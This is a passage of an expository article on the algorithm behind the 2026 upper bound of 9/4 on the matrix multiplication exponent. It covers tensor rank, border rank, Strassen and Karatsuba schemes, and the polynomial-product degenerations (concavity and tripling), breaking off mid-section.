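# The algorithm behind the 9/4 upper bound on the matrix multiplication exponent

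## Matrix multiplication as a tensor, and what was proved in 2026

The matrix multiplication exponent, ω, measures how quickly the number of arithmetic operations needed to multiply two square matrices grows with their size. To compute each entry of a product AB, the method taught in school multiplies the n entries in a row of A by those in a column of B and adds the results, so it uses n³ multiplications for two n-by-n matrices. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that uses about n^2.81 operations. Later work, much of it based on the laser method, lowered the exponent to about 2.3712. In autumn 2026 OpenAI proved that ω is at most 9/4, using a different approach that starts from polynomial multiplication.

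The exponent ω is the smallest number such that, for every δ > 0, some algorithm multiplies n-by-n matrices in at most C·n^(ω+δ) arithmetic operations, where C may depend on δ but not on n. The definition includes δ because a sequence of algorithms can come ever closer to an exponent that none of them attains. ω is defined separately for each field, which is a number system with addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, such as the complex numbers or the integers modulo a prime. The definition does not guarantee that ω is the same for every field.

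The exponent ω is between 2 and 3. The school method shows that ω ≤ 3, and Alman and Vassilevska Williams note that ω ≥ 2 because any algorithm has to output n² entries. Many researchers expected ω to equal 2, a hope that Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) calls "exponent two".

### From one identity to an exponent

For two 2-by-2 matrices with entries a₁₁, …, a₂₂ and b₁₁, …, b₂₂, the school method uses eight multiplications. Strassen's scheme uses seven:

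- m₁ = (a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂)
- m₂ = (a₂₁ + a₂₂) b₁₁
- m₃ = a₁₁ (b₁₂ − b₂₂)
- m₄ = a₂₂ (b₂₁ − b₁₁)
- m₅ = (a₁₁ + a₁₂) b₂₂
- m₆ = (a₂₁ − a₁₁)(b₁₁ + b₁₂)
- m₇ = (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

Additions and subtractions then give the four entries of the product:

- c₁₁ = m₁ + m₄ − m₅ + m₇
- c₁₂ = m₃ + m₅
- c₂₁ = m₂ + m₄
- c₂₂ = m₁ − m₂ + m₃ + m₆

Expanding m₃ + m₅ confirms the entry c₁₂. The sum is (a₁₁b₁₂ − a₁₁b₂₂) + (a₁₁b₂₂ + a₁₂b₂₂), and the a₁₁b₂₂ terms cancel, leaving a₁₁b₁₂ + a₁₂b₂₂.

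The scheme uses one multiplication fewer than the school method but 18 additions instead of four, so it gains little on 2-by-2 matrices of numbers. It is useful because it also works when the entries are themselves matrices. Each of its products has a combination of a's on the left and a combination of b's on the right, and no step swaps the two, so the identity holds even though matrix products depend on the order. To multiply two n-by-n matrices, one can therefore cut each into four blocks of side n/2, apply the scheme to the blocks, and compute each of the seven block products in the same way, down to single numbers. If n = 2^j, the recursion has j levels and ends in 7^j multiplications of numbers, which is n^(log₂ 7), or about n^2.807. The total work, including additions, is also of order 7^j. Each level has seven times as many subproblems as the one above it, each with a quarter as many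 entries, so the work on additions grows by a factor of 7/4 from level to level and the bottom level dominates.

Nothing here depends on the numbers 2 and 7. Take any fixed identity that multiplies v-by-v matrices with r products and never swaps left and right factors. If P(k) is the cost for side k, then P(vk) ≤ r·P(k) + K·k², where K counts the additions in the identity; this is the recurrence in *Improved bound for complexity of matrix multiplication*. It gives P(v^j) of order r^j whenever r exceeds v², and hence

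ω ≤ log r / log v.

(Matrices whose size is not a power of v can be padded with zeros.) To prove an upper bound on ω, it is therefore enough to find one good identity of fixed size. For 16 × 16 matrices, the school method uses 4,096 products and Strassen's scheme, nested four times, uses 2,401. An exponent of 2.3712 corresponds to about 716 products, and an exponent of 9/4 to 512. These last two figures are calculated from the exponents, and no one can write down identities that achieve them at this size. The algorithms of 2026 come close to 9/4 only at immense sizes, and Pass (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication from Polynomial Packings*, calls his own version "galactic".

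### Tensors, legs and rank

To search for such identities systematically, we need an object that represents the computational problem independently of any algorithm. Matrix multiplication is a bilinear map, meaning that it takes two lists of inputs and each output is a sum of terms of the form (coefficient) × (left input) × (right input). Let T(i,j,k) be the coefficient of the product of the i-th left input and the j-th right input in the k-th output. These coefficients form a three-dimensional table called the tensor of the map. Its three directions, or legs, correspond to the left input, the right input and the output.

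The tensor ⟨n,m,p⟩ records the multiplication of an n-by-m matrix by an m-by-p matrix. Its legs have sizes nm, mp and np, and the table holds nmp ones and otherwise zeros. For ⟨2,2,2⟩ that means 64 cells with eight ones, one for each product in the school method. Three very thin cases recur throughout the construction:

- ⟨1,1,k⟩ multiplies one number x by a row y₁, …, y_k and returns xy₁, …, xy_k.
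- ⟨k,1,1⟩ multiplies a column of k numbers by one number.
- ⟨1,k,1⟩ is the dot product x₁y₁ + … + x_k y_k.

The tensor ⟨r⟩ describes r unrelated multiplications x₁y₁, …, x_r y_r. Every algorithm of Strassen's type obtains the desired tensor from ⟨r⟩ by three linear maps, one for each leg. The first forms the combinations of left inputs, the second forms the combinations of right inputs, and the third assembles the outputs. If such maps turn a tensor T into a tensor S, we write S ≤ T and say that S reduces to T. An algorithm for T then gives an algorithm for S with no further multiplications of inputs by inputs. The rank of T is the least r with T ≤ ⟨r⟩. In this notation, Strassen's scheme gives ⟨2,2,2⟩ ≤ ⟨7⟩.

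*Multiplying matrices via polynomials* (Amanov, van den Berg and Zuiddam, 2026) defines ω as the infimum of all τ for which the rank of ⟨n,n,n⟩ is at most a constant times n^τ. This equals the exponent defined by counting arithmetic operations, because additions do not affect the exponent.

In a table of coefficients, only a label distinguishes the output from the inputs, so one can exchange the legs. The tensor ⟨1,1,k⟩ has ones in the cells (1,j,j). Exchanging the first and third legs moves them to (j,j,1), which gives the dot product ⟨1,k,1⟩. Exchanging the first two instead moves them to (j,1,j), which gives ⟨k,1,1⟩. The six ways of permuting the legs of ⟨n,m,p⟩ produce the matrix multiplication tensors with n, m and p in all six orders. Rank does not change, because the three linear maps change places along with the legs. Multiplying a 2-by-3 matrix by a 3-by-4 matrix therefore requires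 as many multiplications as multiplying a 4-by-2 matrix by a 2-by-3 matrix, though the outputs have different sizes.

### Three ways to combine tensors

The tensor product S ⊗ T nests one problem inside another: in the computation that S describes, replace each multiplication of numbers by the computation T. Its table has a cell for every pair of cells, and the entry there is the product of the two entries. For matrices this is the block structure of the previous pages of algebra in compact form:

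⟨n₁,m₁,p₁⟩ ⊗ ⟨n₂,m₂,p₂⟩ = ⟨n₁n₂, m₁m₂, p₁p₂⟩.

For instance, ⟨2,1,1⟩ ⊗ ⟨1,2,1⟩ ⊗ ⟨1,1,2⟩ = ⟨2,2,2⟩, so the tensors for scaling a column, taking a dot product and scaling a row combine to give the tensor for 2×2 matrix multiplication. Equalities here hold up to relabelling inputs and outputs. Unit tensors also multiply, with ⟨r⟩ ⊗ ⟨s⟩ = ⟨rs⟩, so block recursion follows in one line, since ⟨v,v,v⟩ ≤ ⟨r⟩ implies ⟨v^j,v^j,v^j⟩ ≤ ⟨r^j⟩.

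The direct sum S ⊕ T combines two problems that share no inputs or outputs. The smallest example is ⟨1⟩ ⊕ ⟨1⟩ = ⟨2⟩, the problem of computing x₁y₁ and x₂y₂.

In a partial direct sum, the problems share one leg and are otherwise separate. The shared leg is usually the left input, in which case the symbol is ⊕₁. The smallest example is computing xy₁ and xy₂ with the same x in both. This is ⟨1⟩ ⊕₁ ⟨1⟩, which is the same as ⟨1,1,2⟩ and fits into a 1-by-2-by-2 table, while the direct sum ⟨1⟩ ⊕ ⟨1⟩ needs a 2-by-2-by-2 table.

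That last remark holds for any tensor T. If k copies of T share their left input, together they form T ⊗ ⟨1,1,k⟩. If we number the copies s = 1, …, k, the right inputs are pairs (j,s), meaning the j-th input of copy s, and the outputs are pairs (l,s′). A right input of copy s contributes only to outputs of the same copy, so the coefficient at position i, (j,s), (l,s′) is T(i,j,l) if s = s′ and 0 otherwise. This is the product of T(i,j,l) and the coefficient of ⟨1,1,k⟩ at (1,s,s′), which is 1 if s = s′ and 0 otherwise. For matrices, computing AB₁, …, AB_k is the same as multiplying A by the wide matrix [B₁ … B_k], so k copies of ⟨n,m,p⟩ with a common left factor form ⟨n,m,kp⟩.

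A partial direct sum always reduces to the corresponding direct sum, since one can feed the same left input into every copy. The reverse does not hold, and the direct sum can require many more products. Take n matrix-vector products, each with an n-by-n matrix. If they all share the same matrix, they form ⟨n,n,n⟩, which takes about n^(9/4) products by the new bound. If each has its own matrix, there are n³ independent left inputs, and any scheme needs at least n³ products, because with fewer combinations of the left inputs, some change in those inputs would not affect the result. For n = 2, Strassen's algorithm uses seven products when the matrix is shared, while separate matrices require eight. Much of the 2026 construction works with problems that share an input.

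### Identities that hold in the limit

There is a looser kind of identity, in which the answer comes with an error that shrinks along with a parameter ε. Suppose one wants the two outputs

x₀y₀ and x₀y₁ + x₁y₀.

These are the two lowest coefficients of the polynomial product (x₀ + x₁t)(y₀ + y₁t). Three multiplications are enough to compute them, but two are not if the answer has to be exact. The coefficients of the outputs form the matrices E, with a single 1 in the top left corner, and N, with ones off the diagonal. A scheme with two products would write both as combinations of the same two rank-one matrices, which would make N⁻¹E diagonalisable. But N⁻¹E is a nonzero matrix whose square is zero, so it is not diagonalisable.

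Now allow an ε. Compute the two products

p = x₀y₀ and q = (x₀ + εx₁)(y₀ + εy₁).

The first output is p. For the second, expand q and find

(q − p)/ε = x₀y₁ + x₁y₀ + ε·x₁y₁.

The unwanted term approaches 0 as ε does, so two multiplications can approximate the answer arbitrarily closely, although no choice of ε makes the result exact.

The general notion is degeneration. A tensor S is a degeneration of T, written S ⊴ T, if three linear maps whose coefficients are polynomials in ε turn T into

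ε^q·S + (terms with higher powers of ε).

The border rank of S is the least r with S ⊴ ⟨r⟩. In the example, the rank is three and the border rank is two. The definition makes sense over every field, including the integers modulo a prime, where no number is "small", because ε is a formal symbol and the condition concerns only which powers of ε occur.

For the exponent it makes no difference which of the two ranks one uses. The reason is an interpolation argument that Pass attributes to the mathematician Dario Bini, who published it in 1980. After decoding, each output is a polynomial in ε, and the desired answer is one of its coefficients. One can recover a coefficient of a polynomial from the polynomial's values at sufficiently many points. In the example, let q(ε) be the second product. Running it at ε = 1 and at ε = −1 gives

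(q(1) − q(−1))/2 = x₀y₁ + x₁y₀

with no error at all, and together with x₀y₀ that makes three multiplications, as an exact scheme requires. (Over a field where one cannot divide by 2, other evaluations or a direct expansion do the job.) In general, if no power of ε above h occurs, h + 1 runs with different values of ε suffice, and an approximate identity with r products becomes an exact one with (h + 1)r.

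That looks like a heavy surcharge, but one can put off paying it. First nest the approximate identity for side v in itself s times. This yields an approximate identity for side v^s with r^s products, and the highest power of ε has grown only to sh. Converting at this point costs a factor of sh + 1, so the exact identity gives

ω ≤ log r / log v + log(sh + 1) / (s·log v).

The second term tends to 0 as s grows. With h = 2 and s = 100, for example, the extra factor is 201 in total, or about 1.05 per level. Over a finite field with too few different values, one can instead multiply out the polynomials in ε coefficient by coefficient, which adds a factor that again grows only polynomially in s. So if ⟨v,v,v⟩ ⊴ ⟨r⟩, then ω ≤ log r / log v, as for ordinary reductions, and one can use ε freely when searching for good identities.

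A theorem that Arnold Schönhage published in 1981 widens the search further to direct sums of matrix products. If a direct sum of square matrix products of sides n₁, …, n_p is a degeneration of ⟨r⟩, then n₁^ω + … + n_p^ω ≤ r. When all p products have the same side n, this gives ω ≤ log(r/p) / log n, where r/p is each product's share of r. The theorem does not apply to products that share an input, because sharing can produce savings that are impossible for independent products. In the matrix-vector example, sharing the matrix lowers the number of multiplications per product from n² to about n^(5/4). A construction with shared inputs therefore needs some way of separating the products before it can be used to bound ω.

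### Three preprints and their dates

OpenAI keeps its machine-generated mathematics in a public GitHub repository. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *矩阵乘法难题被AI破解？* (2026), counted 730 manuscripts there in late November, in 375 series. An unreleased OpenAI model produced most of them during an evaluation on about 4,000 research problems. The results included in the collection took, on average, about three hours of computing at the level of ChatGPT Pro. Three of the manuscripts concern ω directly.

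*Complex Matrix Multiplication Below 2.258 and Rectangular Bounds*, dated 24 September 2026, proved ω < 2.258 over the complex numbers. Pass describes it as a companion to the result that followed on 2 October, when *An Upper Bound of 9/4 for the Matrix Multiplication Exponent* proved ω ≤ 9/4, also over the complex numbers. The second paper contains the construction that later work explains, simplifies and extends.

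Accounts differ on when the October preprint came out. Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, gives the release date as 2 October. Amanov and colleagues date the manuscript 2 October but say that OpenAI released it on 6 October, together with a formal proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks every step by computer. The later release date fits better with the earliest follow-up proofs they list, which are from 7 October and include three Lean proofs of the bound for every field. Most likely, the manuscript was dated 2 October and became public on 6 October. Maier dates the September preprint to late September, which may also be when it was written rather than released.

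OpenAI added the third manuscript on 24 November, along with eight others. It proves that ω is exactly 9/4 over every field. Its new contribution is the lower bound, which shows that no algorithm can have a smaller exponent; both Maier and 凤凰网 treat the upper bound as already established by then. The accompanying Lean theorem is an equality, so it covers both bounds, but an algorithm with exponent 9/4 for every field was already known.

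The fast algorithm was public at least seven weeks before the November paper that has 9/4 in its title, and three expositions of it had appeared by the end of October. Amanov and colleagues dated theirs 22 October and proved the bound over every field. Shpilka's (2026) *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)* followed on 27 October, and Pass's exposition, which gives a recursive algorithm for integer matrices, on 30 October. OpenAI's October proof had shown that algorithms with exponents arbitrarily close to 9/4 exist, but it did not give one explicitly.

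## The starting tensor: polynomial multiplication

OpenAI's October proof starts from the multiplication of two polynomials, a problem with a much cheaper solution than matrix multiplication. Take a polynomial f with a coefficients x₀, x₁, … and a polynomial g with b coefficients y₀, y₁, …. Their product has a + b − 1 coefficients, and the coefficient of t^k is the sum of all products x_i y_j with i + j = k. The tensor P(a,b) of this map therefore has a one in each cell (i, j, i+j) and zeros elsewhere. As a formula,

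P(a,b) = Σ e_i ⊗ e_j ⊗ e_(i+j), summed over 0 ≤ i < a and 0 ≤ j < b,

where e_i ⊗ e_j ⊗ e_k stands for the table with a single one in cell (i,j,k). The count starts at 0 so that positions match powers of t. The three legs have sizes a, b and a + b − 1, and the table holds ab ones.

The smallest interesting case is P(2,2), the product of two linear polynomials:

(x₀ + x₁t)(y₀ + y₁t) = x₀y₀ + (x₀y₁ + x₁y₀)t + x₁y₁t².

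Its table has 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 cells. Laid flat, with the layer for x₀ on the left and the layer for x₁ on the right, it looks like this:

| | x₀, output 1 | x₀, output t | x₀, output t² | x₁, output 1 | x₁, output t | x₁, output t² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| y₀ | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| y₁ | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

### Why polynomial products are cheap

Multiplying out the brackets takes four products of inputs, one for each one in the table. Three are enough, by a scheme usually credited to Anatoly Karatsuba:

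- p₁ = x₀y₀
- p₂ = x₁y₁
- p₃ = (x₀ + x₁)(y₀ + y₁)

The outer coefficients are p₁ and p₂, and the middle one is p₃ − p₁ − p₂. For (2 + 3t)(5 + 4t), the three products are 10, 12 and 45, so the middle coefficient is 45 − 22 = 23 and the answer is 10 + 23t + 12t².

Karatsuba's scheme is a case of interpolation. The value of fg at a fixed number c is f(c)g(c). Both f(c) and g(c) are linear combinations of the inputs, so computing each value of fg takes one multiplication. A polynomial with a + b − 1 coefficients is determined by its values at a + b − 1 different points, and recovering the coefficients from these values is also linear. In Karatsuba's scheme, p₁ is the value at 0 and p₃ is the value at 1. The product of the leading coefficients, p₂, serves as the value "at infinity".

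For a = b = 100, interpolation takes 199 multiplications, while multiplying out takes 10,000. No scheme can use fewer than a + b − 1, because there are a + b − 1 independent outputs. *Tensor value and the 9/4 bound for matrix multiplication* (Doğan, Lysikov and colleagues, 2026) proves that nesting the problem in itself does not help either, since the average number of multiplications per factor stays at a + b − 1 even in high tensor powers.

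A small finite field may not have enough points. The exact scheme needs a + b − 2 different numbers besides infinity. For P(2,3) that means three numbers, but the field with two elements has only 0 and 1. Four exact multiplications are too few in this case. The left factor of each would be x₀, x₁ or x₀ + x₁, since the field allows no other nonzero combination, so at least two of the four would have the same left factor. Some nonzero f makes that factor zero. At most two products can then be nonzero, which is too few to recover the three coefficients of g, even though fg determines them. The rank is therefore at least five, and five multiplications suffice.

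The border rank is still four, because a degeneration may use the formal parameter ε as an extra point. One evaluates f and g at 0, 1, ε and infinity. Interpolation then involves a division by ε(1 + ε), which one avoids by multiplying the decoded result by that factor. This leaves

(ε + ε²)·fg = ε·fg + ε²·fg,

the desired answer times a power of ε, plus a term of higher order, as the definition of a degeneration requires. Longer polynomials call for more points, and the powers ε, ε², ε³, … supply as many as one likes. By this argument Amanov and colleagues obtain P(a,b) ⊴ ⟨a+b−1⟩ over every field. Since ω is the same for rank and border rank, the shortage of numbers in a finite field does no harm.

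### Where matrices come in

If f has only one coefficient, the polynomial product is a number times a list of b numbers, so P(1,b) is the matrix multiplication tensor ⟨1,1,b⟩. Likewise, P(a,1) is ⟨a,1,1⟩, and exchanging its second and third legs gives the dot product ⟨1,a,1⟩. Every ⟨n,m,p⟩ is the tensor product of ⟨n,1,1⟩, ⟨1,m,1⟩ and ⟨1,1,p⟩. For example, ⟨2,3,4⟩ is the tensor product of P(2,1), of P(3,1) with its second and third legs exchanged, and of P(1,4).

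On its own, this link does not reduce the number of multiplications. The three factors of ⟨2,3,4⟩ take 2, 3 and 4 multiplications, and nesting them takes 2 · 3 · 4 = 24, the same as the school method. A tensor P(1,b) has b ones and border rank b, so interpolation cannot improve on this. Interpolation helps only when both polynomials have at least two coefficients, but then the tensor is no longer a matrix product. For example, P(2,2) cannot be a matrix product because it has 12 cells, and the number of cells of ⟨n,m,p⟩ is always a square, (nmp)².

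To bridge this gap, Li (2026) aims in *Semidirect sums of tensors and the matrix multiplication exponent* to move step by step to smaller lengths, since P(a,b) comes closer to a matrix product as a or b shrinks and is a matrix product when either reaches 1. The important quantity is the number of short products each long one yields.

### The middle product

Exchanging legs produces another operation on polynomials, which the construction needs because the tripling degeneration yields it alongside two ordinary products. Multiply a polynomial with a coefficients by one with a + b − 1 coefficients, and keep only the b coefficients at positions a − 1 to a + b − 2. These are the positions to which every coefficient of the first polynomial contributes. Pass calls the result the middle product. With a = b = 2, for instance,

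(2 + 3t)(1 + 4t + 5t²) = 2 + 11t + 22t² + 15t³,

and the middle product consists of 11 and 22.

To see the connection with P(2,2), recall that its ones are in the cells (i, j, i+j). Exchanging the second and third legs moves them to (i, i+j, j). The right input now has three entries and the output has two:

x₀y₀ + x₁y₁ and x₀y₁ + x₁y₂.

These are the coefficients of t and t² in (x₁ + x₀t)(y₀ + y₁t + y₂t²). The exchange has therefore turned the full product into a middle product, up to relabelling the left polynomial's coefficients in reverse order. In general, exchanging the second and third legs of P(a,b) gives the middle product with a coefficients in the left polynomial and b outputs.

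The exchange also converts the algorithm, since the linear maps change places along with the legs. For each multiplication, the weights of the right inputs in its right factor trade places with the weights that carry its result into the outputs. In Karatsuba's scheme, x₀y₀ enters the first output with weight 1 and the second with weight −1. After the swap, its right factor is therefore y₀ − y₁, and its result enters only the first output. Treating the other two products in the same way gives

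- m₁ = x₀(y₀ − y₁)
- m₂ = x₁(y₂ − y₁)
- m₃ = (x₀ + x₁)y₁

with outputs m₁ + m₃ and m₂ + m₃. For the numerical example, x₀ = 3 and x₁ = 2 because of the reversal, and the three products are −9, 2 and 20. The outputs are −9 + 20 = 11 and 2 + 20 = 22, as they should be.

There are still three multiplications, but now five additions and subtractions instead of four. Pass derives the general rule from the transposition principle, a standard result on exchanging an input with the output of a linear computation. The weights may contain ε, so the exchange also preserves border rank. A middle product therefore takes a + b − 1 multiplications, fewer than the 2a + b − 2 needed to compute the whole product and discard its ends. For a = b = 100, that is 199 multiplications instead of 298.

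### Independent products inside P(n,n)

Conversely, one polynomial product of type P(n,n) can carry out n independent scalar multiplications if the field has at least n elements. Pick n distinct field elements c₁, …, c_n. To compute x₁y₁, …, x_n y_n, choose polynomials f and g, each with n coefficients, such that f(c_i) = x_i and g(c_i) = y_i for every i. The value of fg at c_i is then x_i y_i.

For smaller fields, Amanov and colleagues give a degeneration with the same result. Number the inputs from 0 again, multiply x_i by ε^(2i²) and y_j by ε^(2j²), and multiply the output at position k by ε^(−k²). The term x_i y_j ends up at position i + j with the exponent

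2i² + 2j² − (i + j)² = (i − j)².

This exponent is zero if i = j and positive otherwise, so only the terms x_i y_i survive as ε goes to 0, each at its own position 2i. For n = 3, the coefficient of t² is normally x₀y₂ + x₁y₁ + x₂y₀. After the scaling it is x₁y₁ + ε⁴(x₀y₂ + x₂y₀), and the unwanted terms vanish in the limit. (Multiplying all outputs by one large power of ε removes the negative exponents.)

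Together with interpolation this gives

⟨n⟩ ⊴ P(n,n) ⊴ ⟨2n−1⟩.

Computing a polynomial product uses 2n − 1 scalar multiplications, and converting the product back into scalar multiplications gives n of them. The number of multiplications therefore falls by less than a factor of two, however long the polynomials are.

Nesting a short product in itself is far more wasteful. P(2,2) takes three multiplications and yields two, so ten levels of nesting take 3¹⁰ = 59,049 and yield 2¹⁰ = 1,024. No conversion could yield more, because the left leg has only 1,024 entries. The single long product P(1024,1024) also yields 1,024 multiplications but takes only 2,047.

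### The plan of the proof

The argument has two halves. Interpolation shows that polynomial products are cheap. If one can also turn them efficiently into matrix products, then matrix products must be cheap too. Amanov and colleagues condense the whole proof into one chain of reductions of this kind. Take 18 copies of P(a,a), three in each of the six orders of the legs, and nest them. Each copy costs at most 2a − 1 multiplications whatever the order of its legs, so the nest costs at most (2a − 1)^18. The difficult half is to show that the nest yields the product of two matrices of side a^8, up to factors that become negligible in high tensor powers. Granting that, a^(8ω) ≤ (2a − 1)^18, and hence

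ω ≤ (18/8) · log(2a − 1) / log a.

The fraction 18/8 is 9/4, and the other factor tends to 1 as a grows.

Ignoring constant factors, each leg of the nest has a^18 entries, so the 18 copies could yield matrices of side at most a^9. A conversion that reached this size would give an exponent of 18/9 = 2. The proof obtains matrices of side a^8, smaller by a factor of a, so its exponent is 18/8 = 9/4.

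The formula also shows that no single polynomial tensor gives the theorem. It gives ω ≤ 2.88 with a = 10, about 2.476 with a = 1,000, and about 2.363 with a = 1,000,000. In this simple form, it improves on the old record of 2.3712 only once a reaches roughly 390,000. The 9/4 bound comes from the whole family P(a,a) as a grows. The irreversibility barrier, a general limit on proofs that start from one fixed tensor, also weakens as a grows.

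Earlier work focused on high powers of fixed tensors, above all those that Don Coppersmith and Shmuel Winograd published in 1990. Even OpenAI's September preprint mainly used one of these. Li points out that this tensor describes the multiplication of polynomials modulo t³, which discards t³ and all higher powers. The October preprint removed this truncation and let the polynomials' lengths grow. Li calls the Coppersmith–Winograd tensors "hollow" by comparison. The one with parameter q has 3q + 3 ones and border rank q + 2, so it has at most about three ones per multiplication, while P(n,n) has about n/2, which grows without limit. According to Li, polynomial products were long neglected because older frameworks had no good way to exploit their densely filled middle part. A method for handling sums of tensors that share a leg has since made this possible.

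## Two identities that reshape polynomial products

P(a,b) becomes a matrix product once a or b is 1, so the 2026 construction uses two identities to replace long polynomial products with shorter ones. In both, several products share one factor f with a coefficients, and only the lengths of the polynomials that f multiplies change. The concavity degeneration turns two products of lengths b and b into products of lengths b + 1 and b − 1. The tripling degeneration replaces one long product with three short ones. OpenAI's October preprint combines these identities with inequalities for spectral points, the numerical measures of tensors used in the final analysis. Li states the identities separately from the inequalities.

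### Concavity: from lengths b and b to b + 1 and b − 1

Suppose we can multiply f by any two polynomials g and h with b coefficients each, but we want the products fu and fp, where u has b + 1 coefficients and p has b − 1. Both pairs have 2b coefficients in total, but we still need to pack u and p into g and h so that linear maps can recover fu and fp.

The combination g + th has length b + 1, and the two available products give its product with f:

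fg + t·fh = f(g + th).

So g + th can carry u. To carry p as well, we need to change g and h without changing g + th. Adding −tp to g and p to h does this, because the sum changes by −tp + tp = 0. Every pair (g, h) with g + th = 0 has the form (−tp, p), and −tp fits into b coefficients exactly when p has at most b − 1 coefficients.

To carry both at once, write u = g₀ + th₀, where g₀ consists of the b lowest terms of u and th₀ is its top term. Then set

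g = εg₀ − tp and h = εh₀ + p.

After multiplying both by f, one finds

- fg + t·fh = ε·fu
- fh = fp + ε·fh₀

Dividing the first line by ε gives fu with no error. The second line gives fp plus an error that vanishes with ε.

Take f = 2 + 3t, u = 1 + 4t + 5t² and p = 7, so that b = 2. The encoded polynomials are g = ε(1 + 4t) − 7t and h = 5εt + 7, and the two products are

- fg = −14t − 21t² + ε(2 + 11t + 12t²)
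- fh = 14 + 21t + ε(10t + 15t²)

In fg + t·fh, the terms without ε cancel, leaving ε(2 + 11t + 22t² + 15t³) = ε·fu. As ε tends to 0, fh tends to 14 + 21t = 7f.

As a statement about tensors, this is

P(a,b+1) ⊕₁ P(a,b−1) ⊴ P(a,b) ⊕₁ P(a,b), for b ≥ 2.

The legs have the same sizes on both sides: a for the left input, 2b for the right inputs and 2a + 2b − 2 for the outputs.

### Block-triangular tables

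The role of ε is easier to see in the table of coefficients. For a = b = 2, write f = x₀ + x₁t and describe the pair (g, h) by the coefficients u₀, u₁, u₂ of u and the single coefficient p₀ of p. For outputs, take the four coefficients of fg + t·fh and the two lowest coefficients of fh, which together determine fg and fh. Without any ε, the table looks like this, where each cell shows what multiplies the row's input in the column's output:

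| | fg + t·fh, at 1 | at t | at t² | at t³ | fh, at 1 | at t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀ | x₀ | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₁ | 0 | x₀ | x₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u₂ | 0 | 0 | x₀ | x₁ | 0 | x₀ |
| p₀ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | x₀ | x₁ |

The upper left block is P(2,3) and the lower right block is P(2,1). The lower left block is zero because p contributes nothing to f(g + th). Only the x₀ in the upper right block is unwanted.

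We now multiply the three rows for u and the two columns for fh by ε. This multiplies both diagonal blocks by ε and the unwanted entry by ε², since that entry lies in both a scaled row and a scaled column. The result is ε times the diagonal blocks plus a term of order ε², as the definition of a degeneration requires. The method needs the lower left block to be zero because any entry there would not be scaled and would dominate the other terms for small ε.

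This step from a block-triangular table to its diagonal blocks predates the 2026 proof. Amanov and colleagues trace it to Strassen's 1987 paper on the laser method and restate it without coordinates. Let V₁ be a subspace of the right inputs and W₁ a subspace of the outputs, such that the product of any f with any element of V₁ lies in W₁. The tensor then degenerates to a partial direct sum of two smaller tensors. One is the product restricted to V₁, with outputs in W₁. The other is the product on the quotients, where two right inputs count as the same if they differ by an element of V₁, and two outputs if they differ by an element of W₁.

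For concavity, V₁ consists of the pairs (−tp, p) with p of length b − 1, and W₁ consists of the pairs (−tq, q) with q of length a + b − 2. The condition holds because

f·(−tp, p) = (−t·fp, fp).

Restricted to V₁, the operation is P(a,b−1), the multiplication of f by p. On the quotient, a pair (g, h) is represented by the polynomial g + th, and the operation is P(a,b+1), the multiplication of f by g + th.

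Replacing t with a higher power of t gives a more general exchange, in which lengths b and c with b ≥ c become b + d and c − d, for any d smaller than c. Repeating such exchanges can turn any list of lengths into a more spread-out list with the same number of products and the same total. For example, ten copies of P(3,3) that share f yield nine copies of P(3,1), which are matrix products, and one copy of P(3,21). The total length stays at 30, so concavity can produce many products of length 1 only by putting the remaining length into other products.

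### The same identity from symmetry

Over the complex numbers, Amanov and colleagues also derive concavity from the representation theory of SL₂, the group of 2-by-2 matrices with determinant 1. Replacing each power t^k with x^k y^(d−k) turns a polynomial with d + 1 coefficients into one whose terms all have degree d. A matrix in SL₂ acts on such polynomials by a linear substitution in x and y. Substituting in two factors and then multiplying them gives the same result as multiplying first and then substituting, so multiplication is compatible with the group's action.

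Let V_d be the space of these polynomials of degree d. A pair (g, h) is an element of V_(b−1) ⊗ V₁, and the Clebsch–Gordan rule, a standard result on such products, splits this space into two parts:

V_(b−1) ⊗ V₁ ≅ V_b ⊕ V_(b−2).

The parts have dimensions b + 1 and b − 1, the two lengths in the concavity degeneration. The output space likewise splits into V_(a+b−1) and V_(a+b−3).

In coordinates that respect these splittings, the table has four blocks, each compatible with the group. The block that would send products of f with elements of V_(b−2) to V_(a+b−1) must be zero, because the tensor product of V_(a−1) and V_(b−2) contains no part of degree higher than a + b − 3. Each diagonal block must be a multiple of polynomial multiplication, since no other maps are compatible. Neither multiple can be zero, because some inputs or outputs would then go unused, and the original table uses them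 all. The table is therefore block-triangular with the required diagonal blocks, and scaling by ε removes the remaining off-diagonal block in the limit ε → 0.

This argument explains where the lengths b + 1 and b − 1 come from, but it can fail in positive characteristic, where adding 1 to itself enough times gives 0. The simplest failure is at b = 2 in characteristic 2. Over the complex numbers, V₁ ⊗ V₁ splits into a symmetric part, spanned by x⊗x, y⊗y and x⊗y + y⊗x, and an antisymmetric part, spanned by x⊗y − y⊗x. If 1 + 1 = 0, then x⊗y − y⊗x equals x⊗y + y⊗x, so the antisymmetric part lies inside the symmetric part and the two no longer span the space. Amanov and colleagues note that over such a field the space is not even isomorphic to the sum of the two representations.

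The version with a subspace and a quotient avoids the problem because it does not need a splitting that respects the group. The subspace V₁ always exists, any complement of it works, and the maps (g, h) → g + th and p → (−tp, p) use only the coefficients 1 and −1. Concavity therefore holds over every field.

### Tripling: a third product in the gap

There is a simple way to obtain two products from one. Given g₁ and g₂ of length b, form

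g = g₁ + t^(a+b−1)·g₂.

Then fg = fg₁ + t^(a+b−1)·fg₂. The first term ends at position a + b − 2 and the second begins just after it, so one can read off both products. In this plain packing, g has length 2b + a − 1, but only 2b of its coefficients carry data. The other a − 1, between g₁ and g₂, are zeros that keep the two products from overlapping. For a = b = 3, g has eight coefficients, and those at positions 3 and 4 are zero.

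The tripling degeneration puts these coefficients to work. First shift the upper polynomial, now called g₃, up by another b positions. The gap in g then has a + b − 1 coefficients, and b positions of fg between the two products are empty. Fill the gap with a polynomial q of length a + b − 1, multiplied by ε:

g = g₁ + ε·t^b·q + t^(2b+a−1)·g₃.

The product is

fg = fg₁ + ε·t^b·fq + t^(2b+a−1)·fg₃.

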